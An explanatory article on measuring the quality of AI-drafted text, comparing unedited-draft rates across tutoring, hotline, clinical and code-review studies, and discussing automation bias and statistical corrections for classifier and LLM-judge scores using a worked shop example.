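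The rates differed widely in Banstola and colleagues' data. Six analysts used the assistant on 108 alerts in 2026. They filed its text verbatim in 32% of cases, filed a report at least 95% similar to the draft in 55%, and reused at least some of the text in 91%. But they kept its verdict on whether the alert was malicious in only 67% of cases. In 34 cases, they deleted the action it recommended, but those reports had a median similarity of 94% to the drafts. An analyst can reverse a decision by deleting a sentence, which hardly affects a similarity score.

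### LearnLM in British classrooms

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a test of unedited use that Google and the tutoring platform Eedi ran in May and June 2025. The trial involved 165 mathematics students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. The model was LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had fine-tuned for teaching.

When students answered the first question on a topic wrongly, 91 received a pre-written hint and 74 entered a live chat with a tutor. For each chat, the software randomly assigned the tutor either to write the messages or to supervise LearnLM, which drafted them. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers. In the supervised chats, they had to approve, edit or replace each draft before the student saw it, and were told to revise it until they would be satisfied sending it themselves.

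LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts, and the tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unedited. They changed only one or two characters in about 73 more, nearly always to remove or replace an emoji. Counting those as unedited raises the share to 76.4%. Allowing changes of up to ten characters would raise it to about 79%, so the choice of limit matters little. The total includes every draft, because a tutor had to deal with each one, and complete rewrites counted as edits.

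Tutors edited or rewrote the other 926 drafts, with a median change of 59 characters. The paper describes this as "just a few words", but LearnLM was instructed to keep messages to one line where possible. In a 120-character message, 59 characters is about half the text.

Pacing was the most common reason for an edit (44.3%). LearnLM tended to keep questioning students who had already found the answer and wanted to move on. In one case, a student had answered correctly and LearnLM's draft asked for an explanation, but the tutor gave the explanation instead. Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% changed its tone. A reviewer who read the drafts later might well accept many of those with poor pacing, because the problem was the student's patience and not the wording, so the usable share could be higher than the unedited share.

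After the trial, tutors reviewed the edits and found no harmful content and five factual errors, which the paper reports as 0.1% of all 3,617 drafts. The review covered only the 926 edited drafts, so the rate among the drafts examined was 0.5%. It could not have caught errors in drafts that tutors sent unedited.

In one of the five errors, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. The tutor corrected it by changing one character, so this draft is among the 76.4% with "zero or minimal edits". The headphone draft would be as well.

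After a mistake, 93.0% of students answered the same question correctly following a supervised chat with LearnLM, compared with 91.2% following a chat with a tutor alone and 65.4% following a hint. On the first question of the next topic, students who had chatted with LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those taught by a tutor alone, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. These results depend on the tutors' corrections, so they don't show how well students would have done with the unedited drafts.

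### A crisis hotline

*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate that looks similar. The study covered a WhatsApp hotline in India where counsellors could ask an AI copilot for a draft and then send, edit or reject it. Between March and October 2025, 108 counsellors using the copilot sent 94,209 messages, and 70.5% apparently had no substantial edits, defined as a BLEU score above 0.9 between the draft and the message sent. Pham and colleagues chose this cut-off after reading examples, in which higher scores usually meant small changes of punctuation or wording.

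The 70.5% may also include rejected drafts. To study edits, Pham and colleagues started with all 94,209 messages and excluded those where the counsellor had rejected the draft and those without substantial edits, which left 27,778. The 66,431 excluded messages make up the 70.5%, and they don't report how many of these were rejections. If counsellors had rejected the draft for 10% of all messages, the share sent without substantial edits would be 60.5% of all messages, or 67.2% of those where they used the draft. The 70.5% is best read as an upper limit on the share sent without substantial edits, and the share sent with no edits is unknown.

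When counsellors edited substantially, they most often removed a question, in about 55% of cases. They removed an expression of empathy in about a third of cases. Like the tutors, they often thought the model asked too many questions. One counsellor said the copilot also moved on to ways of coping "way too soon".

A few heavy users may account for much of the total. Of the 28 counsellors listed by Pham and colleagues, two had requested more than 10,000 drafts each by March 2026, and seven had requested fewer than 100 each. If heavy users edit less, the unedited share of all messages will be higher than a typical counsellor's. Suppose one agent in the shop handles 600 drafts and sends 90% unedited, while four others handle 100 each and send 40% unedited. Customers then receive 70% of all drafts unedited, but the average agent sends only 50% unedited.

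### Clinical notes and patient messages

Physicians edit most AI-written notes, but often only slightly. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used it for 7,545 notes. Because of technical problems, editing data were available for only 960 of those notes, nearly all in family practice and internal medicine. Physicians left 143 of the 960 (14.9%) unedited, and the median share of words changed was 9.0%.

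The software's vendor calculated the share retained as 1 minus the ratio of word edits to words in the final note. Taylor and colleagues present the remainder as the percentage of AI-generated words changed, but it also counts words the physician added. If a physician adds 100 words to a 300-word draft and changes nothing else, the formula gives 25% changed, although every word the software wrote is still there.

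Longer texts are less likely to need no edits. If each word independently had a 0.5% chance of needing a change, 90% of 20-word messages would need no edits (0.995²⁰), but only 13% of 400-word notes would (0.995⁴⁰⁰). Real edits cluster, so the actual gap would be smaller.

Physicians also rated a separate sample of 356 notes for errors, omissions and bias, and gave 68% the top score. This is far above the 14.9% left unedited, which suggests that physicians often change notes they have no serious complaint about. But they didn't rate whether a note was ready to sign, so the 68% doesn't measure the share usable without editing. They judged that 5.3% of the notes had an error that posed a risk of serious harm if left uncorrected.

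Studies of patient messages more often find low use of AI drafts than high use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots seldom used AI drafts and almost always had to edit them. At Stanford, clinicians used 8% of the drafts that Chen and colleagues examined.

A Dutch hospital had a much higher rate. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians in Groningen for 16 weeks in 2024, who could reply using drafts from GPT-4. They started 529 of their 919 replies (58%) from the draft and the rest from a blank page. Only 227 replies kept at least 10% of the draft's text, which is 43% of those started from a draft and 25% of all replies.

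Even the 43% depends on the measure. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues set the 10% cut-off using BLEU-1, a version of BLEU that compares only single words. Replies below the cut-off had a median BLEU-1 of 0.01 but a median of 0.58 on ROUGE-1, another measure of shared words. Clinicians had therefore discarded almost all of the draft according to BLEU-1, but kept more than half of it according to ROUGE-1. The study's "words adjusted" figure doesn't show which is closer to the truth, because it compares only the lengths of the draft and the reply, so replacing every word without changing the length would count as 0% adjusted.

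Clinicians saved little time with the drafts. Their median total response time was 153 seconds when they kept at least 10% of the draft and 157 seconds when they started from a blank page, which isn't a significant difference. With a draft, they spent less time typing but more time reading before they began.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) gives contradictory figures for the share of messages used without editing. The paper studies a system that poses as a fraud victim so that scammers will reveal their bank accounts. It divides unedited messages by messages reviewed and reports 1,905 out of 2,760, or 69%. But its breakdown of edits by size covers 58% of messages, which would leave only 42% unedited, and elsewhere it says that operators adopted fewer than half unchanged.

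The average edit distance is also unclear. The formula covers only edited messages, but the reported median is zero, so the reported average of 14.4 characters must include unedited ones. If 1,905 messages were unedited, the average for the rest would be about 46 characters.

| Study | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | No edits | All 3,617 drafts | 74.4% |
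| Pham and colleagues | BLEU above 0.9, plus any rejected drafts | 94,209 messages by copilot users | 70.5% |
| Siadati and colleagues | No edits | 2,760 drafts reviewed | 69% (or about 42%) |
| Banstola and colleagues | Text used verbatim | 108 alerts that analysts chose | 32% |
| Taylor and colleagues | No edits | 960 notes with data, of 7,545 | 14.9% |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | At least 10% of the draft kept | 529 replies begun from a draft | 43% |
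| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | At least 10% of the draft kept | All 919 replies | 25% |

Tutors were approving single lines of chat, while physicians were signing medical records, so this table does not show that LearnLM writes five times as many good drafts as the note-taking software. The median change to the notes was 9.0% of words, so more than half would pass if the standard were at most 10% of words changed.

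The products also gave people different choices. LearnLM's tutors had to act on every draft and could approve it unedited. The Dutch clinicians could skip the draft, but had to open it before sending it. The security analysts chose which alerts to give the assistant, and may have picked those they expected it to handle well.

A human baseline would make these rates easier to interpret. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) measures how often an editor left another person's translation unchanged. The shop could get its own baseline by mixing unmarked replies from experienced agents into the drafts. If agents sent only 80% of their colleagues' replies unedited, the generator's 74% would be close to the best rate the shop could expect.

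### How certain is a rate from a few reviewers?

The usual margin of error treats each draft as independent, so it is too small when a few people each review many drafts, because their habits affect every draft they handle. Taylor and colleagues found that the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians.

Suppose five of the shop's agents each review 200 drafts and send 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of them unedited. The average is 70%. Treating the 1,000 drafts as independent gives a 95% margin of error of:

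1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

Treating each agent's rate as a single observation gives a very different answer. The standard deviation of the five rates is 15.8 points, and the multiplier for a 95% interval from five observations is 2.78:

2.78 × 15.8 / √5 ≈ 20 percentage points

The shop can therefore say only that the rate for agents like these is probably between 50% and 90%. Reviewing another 1,000 drafts with the same five agents would hardly narrow the interval, but recruiting more agents would. The smaller margin is appropriate only if the shop wants the rate for just these five agents.

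When a study publishes only its totals, readers can estimate the effect of clustering. If each person reviews about m drafts, the n drafts carry roughly as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between outcomes for two drafts reviewed by the same person. It is 0 if reviewers all behave alike and 1 if each reviewer treats every draft the same way. LearnLM's 17 tutors handled an average of about 213 drafts each. If ρ were 0.05, individual tutors' rates would typically differ from the average by about 10 points, and the 3,617 drafts would be worth about 312 independent ones. The margin of error on the 74.4% would grow from 1.4 points to about 5, and would be larger still if some tutors handled many more drafts than others. The problem is more serious for Banstola and colleagues' rates, because three analysts supplied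 100 of the 108 alerts.

Another method, the cluster bootstrap, draws whole reviewers at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the interval, though with only five reviewers it is likely to be too narrow. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same method to whole collaborations between a person and an AI agent, since replies within one collaboration are related. On average, 52% of the people who judged an agent's original reply said it had failed, compared with 32% for a rewritten version.

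That study compares two replies written at the same point in the same collaboration, which removes much of the variation between collaborations. The shop can make a similar comparison when it tests a new generator, by giving every agent drafts from both the old and new generators. If the five agents' unedited shares are 4, 6, 10, 14 and 16 points higher with the new generator, the average gain is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The shop could then be fairly confident that agents leave more of the new drafts unedited, though its estimate of either generator's unedited share would still be very uncertain.

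## Does an unedited output mean a good one?

An unedited draft is more likely to be good than an edited one, but people sometimes leave bad drafts alone because they are in a hurry, trust the model or don't notice that something is missing. They also needlessly edit good drafts to suit their own style, tone or habits.

Suppose the electronics shop switches off its filter for a week, so agents see all 1,000 drafts. Careful reviewers would accept 700 of them.

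| | Sent unedited | Edited or discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable drafts | 490 | 210 | 700 |
| Unacceptable drafts | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 610 | 390 | 1,000 |

The usable share is 70%, but the unedited share is 61%. Agents sent 120 bad drafts unedited, which raised the unedited share by 12 points, and changed 210 good drafts, which lowered it by 21. If they had changed only 120 good drafts, the unedited share would have matched the usable share at 70%, even though 120 customers would still have received a bad reply.

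Let a be the share of drafts that are acceptable, e the share of good drafts that agents edit or discard, and m the share of bad drafts that they send unedited:

unedited share = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)m

Here e is 30% and m is 40%, so the unedited share rises by only 3 points when the share of acceptable drafts rises by 10 points. If agents are rushed before Christmas and send more bad drafts unedited, so that m rises to 60%, the unedited share rises by 6 points. It would rise by the same amount if the share of acceptable drafts rose by 20 points.

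### Errors that physicians missed

An m of 40% is realistic for some work. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. They asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-written replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one left out urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

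PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 physicians would correct the errors in four AI-drafted replies to patients. On average, the physicians missed the errors in 66.6% of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of them missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without any edits. These figures imply that in 22% to 32% of cases, a physician edited the draft but left the error in. The unedited share therefore understates how many faulty replies patients would have received.

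In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. A shop that asked its agents whether they liked the drafts would learn little about how many errors they were missing.

The exact rates are uncertain because the simulation had 20 physicians with four faulty drafts each, and people may be more careful with real patients. But Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' attention slipped because most drafts were sound. If so, errors might be even harder to catch in practice, where they may be rarer than four in 18. All the physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how often they would have missed the blood clot when writing their own replies.

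Part of the explanation is probably automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

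| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was incorrect. The study tested a simulated product with a high error rate, so the percentages don't carry over directly to reviewing prose.

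Withholding wrong outputs, as a filter does, should reduce this bias. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians making treatment decisions. Wrong AI predictions made the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI, and withholding those predictions restored some of that accuracy. However, clinicians were more likely to undertreat patients when predictions were withheld. The shop should therefore also check the replies that agents write when the filter gives them no draft.

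### Disagreements that leave no trace, and edits to good drafts

People also leave drafts unedited when they have noticed something they would have said differently. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o directly, and a third told the model what to change. One surgeon, who edited only where he strongly disagreed, left in advice that patients could wash their hair after a week because it was "not completely wrong", although he would have said two weeks.

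The way people edit also affected the rate. For the same questions, the surgeons left 76.4% of drafts unedited when they could type into them and 64.6% when they had to give the model instructions.

Most of the surgeons' changes did not fix mistakes. Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions of redundant detail, 43 additions, nine changes of wording or structure, and only 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content. Some corrections mattered a great deal. For example, one draft for patients stated that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, when they do use needles for some steps. If a log records only that a draft was edited, this draft gets the same label as one that was a sentence too long.

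Even a good reply written by a human might need heavy editing before a colleague would send it. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* had three clinicians answer the same 40 patient messages and compared the content of their replies. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would have saved only 24% of the expected editing, about the same as the 25–26% for the best AI models. The clinicians differed most over treatment plans and what patients should do if they got worse. Some thought these backup plans burdened patients more than they helped.

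That 24% probably exaggerates how much people would edit, because it assumes each clinician would insist on the reply they wrote independently. The eye surgeons' behaviour suggests people accept a lot of text they wouldn't have written. Still, the comparison shows why an unedited share of 100% is not a sensible target, even for a perfect generator.

### What an average hides

Some people never edit model outputs. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,349 AI-written comments on students' short answers. Teachers could accept, edit or rewrite each comment before the student saw it. They accepted 1,050 (77.8%) unchanged, but 57 of the 117 teachers never edited one. Half of the teachers edited fewer than 6% of their comments, while the top tenth edited about two-thirds.

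An average of 77.8% may therefore describe few of the teachers. Suppose the 57 teachers who never edited handled as many comments each as the other 60. The teachers who did edit would then have left only about 57% unchanged, and those who never edited would account for the rest of the average. If the teachers who never edited weren't reading the comments, their acceptances are not evidence of quality. The average would also rise whenever another teacher like them joined, and a better generator could raise it only through the teachers who sometimes edit.

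However, a teacher who never edited a comment may still have read them. Teachers handled an average of 11.5 comments each, with a standard deviation of 39.6. For the spread to be that wide, at least one teacher must have handled about 146 comments, more than a tenth of the total, so many others must have handled very few. If every teacher had the same 22.2% chance of editing any comment, 47% of those who saw three comments would never edit one (0.778³). Chance could therefore explain some of the apparent concentration of edits.

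The shop should publish the spread across its agents alongside the average, and show how many drafts each agent handled. It should include agents who have never edited a draft. Leaving them out would bias the figure downwards, because it would exclude an agent who saw three good drafts and rightly sent them all but still count one who only changed a greeting.

### Closed comments and repaired code

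In code review, the equivalent of an unedited draft is a comment that the programmer acts on. Alenezi argues that applying a suggested edit, closing a comment's discussion thread and repairing the fault are different outcomes. In his example, a function should reject any quantity of zero or less but accepts −3. A reviewer points this out, and the programmer makes four changes.

| Change | Has the line changed since the comment? | Does the code now reject −3? | Is the fault gone? |
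|---|---|---|---|
| Reformats the line | Yes | No | No |
| Rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moves the check to a helper function that also rejects zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alters the helper, which accepts zero again | Yes | Yes | No |

A system that treats any changed line as a repair would record a success at the first step and never revise that result. If it tested the reviewer's own example instead, it would avoid that mistake but make another at the second step.

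To measure such errors, Alenezi built 441 simulated histories from small programs with known faults. The changed-line rule marked 72.9% of the remaining faults as resolved. It also missed 41 real repairs because the programmer had fixed the fault by adding code around the original line. Only 53% of the cases it labelled as fixed had actually been fixed.

Running tests after each relevant change worked much better. When the reviewer's example was the only test, 37% of the remaining faults still passed as fixed. With three tests per fault, that fell to 11%. The rate was 13% when an AI agent wrote the three tests using only the review comment and the original code. A separately written set of hidden tests determined whether the fault was gone.

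These percentages depend on how Alenezi constructed the histories, which included many purely cosmetic changes, so they aren't estimates of how often real programmers leave faults in place. They do show how a resolution rate like Atlassian's can be high with few repairs.

Other studies count resolved threads. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined comments by three AI coding agents in 341 open-source projects. It classed a comment as useful if a human marked its thread as resolved or developers said they had dealt with it. By that definition, 37,512 of 53,086 comments (71%) were useful. But a programmer can mark a thread as resolved after deciding the comment was wrong, or just to tidy up.

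An unresolved comment is just as hard to interpret. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, 14,596 received no reply, so there is no recorded reason for leaving them unresolved. Cynthia and colleagues read a sample of the 1,056 discussions that did include a reply. The most common explanations were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the programmer had written the code that way on purpose.

### Do unedited drafts save time?

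An organisation may care more about whether a draft saved people work than about whether they edited it. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, surgeons took an average of 52.0 seconds to write an answer from scratch and 27.9 seconds when they were given a draft they could edit directly. But when they did edit the draft, they took 50.2 seconds, almost as long as writing from scratch. These averages imply that surgeons spent about 21 seconds on each draft they didn't edit, so nearly all the time saved came from unedited drafts.

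That saving is worthwhile only if the answers were good, and on average they were. Other surgeons rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven of those made by editing a draft directly.

Studies in hospitals have mostly found smaller savings or none. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, which covers 23 studies of patient messages from 2023 to 2025, found no strong evidence that drafts save time, but clinicians felt less burdened and often believed they were working faster. One of the studies, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (2024), covered 122 physicians and linked drafts to longer reading times, longer replies and no change in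 the time spent replying.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that Dutch clinicians who kept at least 10% of a draft spent 14 fewer seconds writing but took 19 seconds longer to start. Those who started from a draft and discarded nearly all of it spent a median of 100 seconds writing, compared with 88 seconds for those who started from a blank page.

A larger study at NYU did find that drafts saved time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians responded about 20 seconds faster when they used a draft, based on more than 55,000 messages from 2023 and 2024. But they used only about a fifth of the drafts, and the software displayed a draft even when they didn't want one. There were about four unused drafts for each one used, so the 20-second saving disappears if clinicians spend more than five seconds reading each unused draft. The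 researchers estimated that reading a draft along with the patient's message increases reading time by 135%.

A newer randomised trial also found no clear effect on time. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) assigned physicians at Kyoto University Hospital either to edit AI drafts or to write documents themselves. Seventeen physicians completed the trial, each writing two documents for six invented patients. With AI drafts, discharge summaries took 59 seconds less and referral letters 53 seconds more, but neither difference was statistically significant. Five specialists scored the documents out of 10 without knowing who or what had written them.

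| | Discharge summaries | Referral letters |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft, unedited | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Physician alone | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| AI draft edited by a physician | 7.8 | 8.0 |

In this trial, editing was worth the time because it turned the worst documents into the best. A hospital that rewarded physicians for leaving drafts unedited would have saved time but lost that improvement. However, the trial was small, and only one specialist scored each case.

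Most of these results come from older or cheaper models, and better drafts may give different results. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts without knowing which system wrote them. On a four-point scale of editing effort, drafts from the hospital software company Epic averaged 2.38, while those from two systems using newer models averaged 1.46 and 1.41. The study didn't measure editing time. Physicians say drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), but the systematic review found that clinicians' impressions of time saved can be more favourable than the measurements.

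### Making the unedited share more trustworthy

Despite these problems, the unedited share has advantages. It takes almost no extra work to measure once the software saves the draft and the final message, and it covers every draft instead of a small sample. It also reflects what people did when a real customer was waiting, whereas a reviewer who says "I would send this" is only predicting.

Whether a draft gets edited depends on the text as well as on the editor. Borchers and colleagues trained models to predict from a comment's wording whether a teacher would change it, then tested them on teachers who weren't in the training data. The best model ranked an edited comment above an unedited one 75% of the time (95% interval 54% to 77%), compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues found fewer errors in the drafts that Stanford's clinicians used than in those they didn't. If the shop's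 agents and their workload stay much the same, a sudden fall in the unedited share is a good reason to look at the drafts.

To learn what the share means, the shop needs to estimate the two errors. The most direct way is a blind audit, in which experienced staff judge a random sample of original drafts without knowing what the agents did with them. The sample should include both edited and unedited drafts, unlike the LearnLM review, which covered only edited ones. In the shop's week without a filter, a large enough audit would find about 80% of the unedited drafts acceptable and about 54% of the edited or discarded ones. The usable share is then:

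0.61 × 0.80 + 0.39 × 0.54 ≈ 0.70

Auditors need to see the returns policy and the customer's order. They should also see the final messages for some edited drafts, since Biro and colleagues' results suggest that many edits leave the main error in place.

The shop could measure m more directly by occasionally planting a faulty draft in an agent's queue, such as one offering 60 days for returns, and having the software stop it before it reaches the customer. If agents send 40 of 100 such drafts unedited, m is about 40%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, including omissions, and be rare enough that agents don't become unusually alert. The shop should also tell its staff about the tests.

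Given m and e, the shop can rearrange the earlier formula to estimate the usable share from the unedited share, u:

a = (u − m) / (1 − e − m)

With u at 61%, m at 40% and e at 30%, this gives the correct 70%. But the result is very sensitive to m, and would be 74% if m were 35% or 64% if m were 45%. With only 100 planted errors, the shop can't tell these values of m apart, so planted errors are better for checking whether agents are paying attention than for correcting the unedited share.

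Reading time is an easier check. A person reading four words a second needs about ten seconds for a 40-word draft, so an agent who opens and sends it within three seconds can't have read it properly. The shop could leave these drafts out when it reports the unedited share, or audit them more often. A long delay is much weaker evidence that the agent read the draft, since they may have been on the phone. For this reason, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues excluded messages with more than ten minutes between viewing and replying.

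The shop can also track what happens after a message goes out by counting complaints, refunds and customers who write again about the same problem. In software, the equivalent is to run tests that the programmer hasn't seen. Comparing edited drafts with unedited ones would mislead, because agents may edit more when a request is difficult, and difficult requests lead to more complaints anyway. A fairer test would have a second agent check and correct a random half of the unedited drafts before they go out, then compare complaints about the two halves. Collecting enough complaints to compare would take time. If 20% of unedited drafts are bad and one in ten customers who receive a bad reply complains, 500 unchecked drafts would produce only about ten complaints about bad replies.

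## Can the classifier's score replace human review as a measure?

A classifier's scores can reduce the number of outputs people need to review, but they can't replace human review entirely, because only human labels show how often the classifier is wrong.

The classifier's scores are appealing because they can cover every draft. Suppose the electronics shop generates 20,000 drafts a month and its reviewers have time to label 200. The classifier can score every draft on the day it is written, so the shop can compare products, weeks or versions of a prompt. If 1% of drafts are about headphones, the reviewers' sample will contain only about two of them.

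### Why the pass rate isn't the usable share

The simplest approach is to report the pass rate as the usable share, but the pass rate also depends on how strict the filter is. The shop's more lenient filter passes 90% of acceptable drafts and 20% of unacceptable ones, so when 70% of drafts are acceptable, it passes 69% of all drafts. The close match is a coincidence, since the shop's original filter passes only 60% of the same drafts.

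The shop can correct the pass rate in the same way as the unedited share, using the classifier's errors instead of the agents'. Let a be the true share of acceptable drafts, and let specificity be the share of unacceptable drafts the filter blocks (80% for the lenient filter):

pass rate = a × recall + (1 − a) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for a gives the correction:

true share = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

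For the lenient filter, that is (0.69 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.49/0.70, which is 70%.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses. It is also the fraction of any real change that shows up in the pass rate. If a better generator raises the true share of acceptable drafts from 70% to 85%, the pass rate rises from 69% to 79.5%, a gain of 10.5 points instead of 15. With this filter, the pass rate is too high when fewer than two-thirds of drafts are acceptable and too low when more are.

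In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same formula for LLM judges, whose raw verdicts developers often report as if they were correct.

When the thing being counted is rare, a few more errors on the calibration set can change the correction's result substantially. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs of items from scientific reviews were similar, with GPT-5.4 as the classifier. On a calibration set, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If a classifier with these error rates labelled 5% of all pairs similar, the corrected share would be about 2%. If it had misclassified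 six of the 94 dissimilar pairs instead of three, the corrected share would be negative.

The formula doesn't help when a judge flags no failures, because scaling up zero still gives zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a system that carries out transactions for users, and that flagged no failures in one batch. The paper concludes that, without independent human data, a 0% failure rate from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate.

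### Combining scores with a small human sample

The shop has to estimate recall and specificity from human labels, so the corrected share also has a margin of error. If the classifier scores 20,000 drafts and reviewers label a random 200, the 95% margin is about 6.6 points. The reviewers' 200 verdicts alone give a margin of 6.4 points, so adding the classifier's scores doesn't make the estimate more precise.

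A sufficiently accurate classifier would make the correction better than using the labels alone. By Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula, if 70% of drafts are acceptable, a classifier that is equally good at recognising acceptable and unacceptable drafts has to be right about 87% of the time. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' replies, was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

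Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method from 2023, makes better use of the same data. It starts from the reviewers' verdicts and uses the classifier to check whether their sample was unusually easy or hard. Suppose reviewers accept 74% of the 200 drafts. The classifier passes 73% of those drafts but only 69% of all drafts, which suggests that the sample was easier than average and the 74% is too high. PPI lowers it:

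estimate = share accepted in sample − λ × (pass rate in sample − pass rate overall)

74% − 0.7 × (73% − 69%) ≈ 71%

The original method sets the weight λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that gives the smallest margin of error, which is about 0.7 here. If the classifier is useless, the best λ is 0 and the estimate equals the reviewers' figure.

The table compares the methods using the variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. It assumes 200 random labels, a true share of 70% and a very large number of scored drafts.

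| Method | Margin with the shop's classifier (recall 90%, specificity 80%) | Margin with a weak classifier (recall 70%, specificity 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' labels alone | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Correction formula | 6.6 points | 21.6 points |
| PPI with a weight of 1 | 5.0 points | 7.9 points |
| PPI with the best weight | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |

With the shop's classifier, tuned PPI needs about 104 labels to match the precision of 200 labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives the fraction of labels saved as roughly the square of the correlation between machine and human scores, when there are far more scored outputs than labelled ones. The shop's correlation of 0.69 therefore saves about 48% of the labels, while a correlation of 0.3 would save only 9%.

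Current LLM judges can fall near the lower end of that range on matters of taste. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between two chatbots' replies 68.34% of the time. If both choices were equally common and it erred equally often in each direction, the correlation between its choices and people's would be about 0.37 and the saving about 13%.

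Chen, Lu and colleagues also tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes as labels. The judges were GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, and J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the correction formula and 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI. The 41 to 49 labels alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide by the usual formula, so the machine verdicts seem to have added nothing with judges this weak and so few labels.

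PPI also requires the labelled drafts to be a random sample of the drafts being measured. If reviewers see mostly low-scoring drafts, the standard formula will give a wrong estimate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of PPI in AI evaluation assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label, though newer versions relax this assumption.

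### Reusing old labels

One advantage of the correction formula over PPI is that the shop can sometimes reuse last month's labels. Suppose the true share rises from 70% to 85% while recall and specificity stay the same. The pass rate becomes 79.5%, and the formula correctly returns 85%. Ordinary PPI with the old labels would return 80.5%, because it would still add last month's one-point correction to the pass rate.

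But reuse is safe only if the classifier's error rates stay the same, and a new generator can change them. Suppose the new generator's mistakes are harder to spot, so specificity falls from 80% to 60% while the true share stays at 70%. The pass rate rises by 6 points to 75%. The formula, still using the old specificity, returns 79%, so the corrected estimate rises by 9 points even though the true share hasn't changed.

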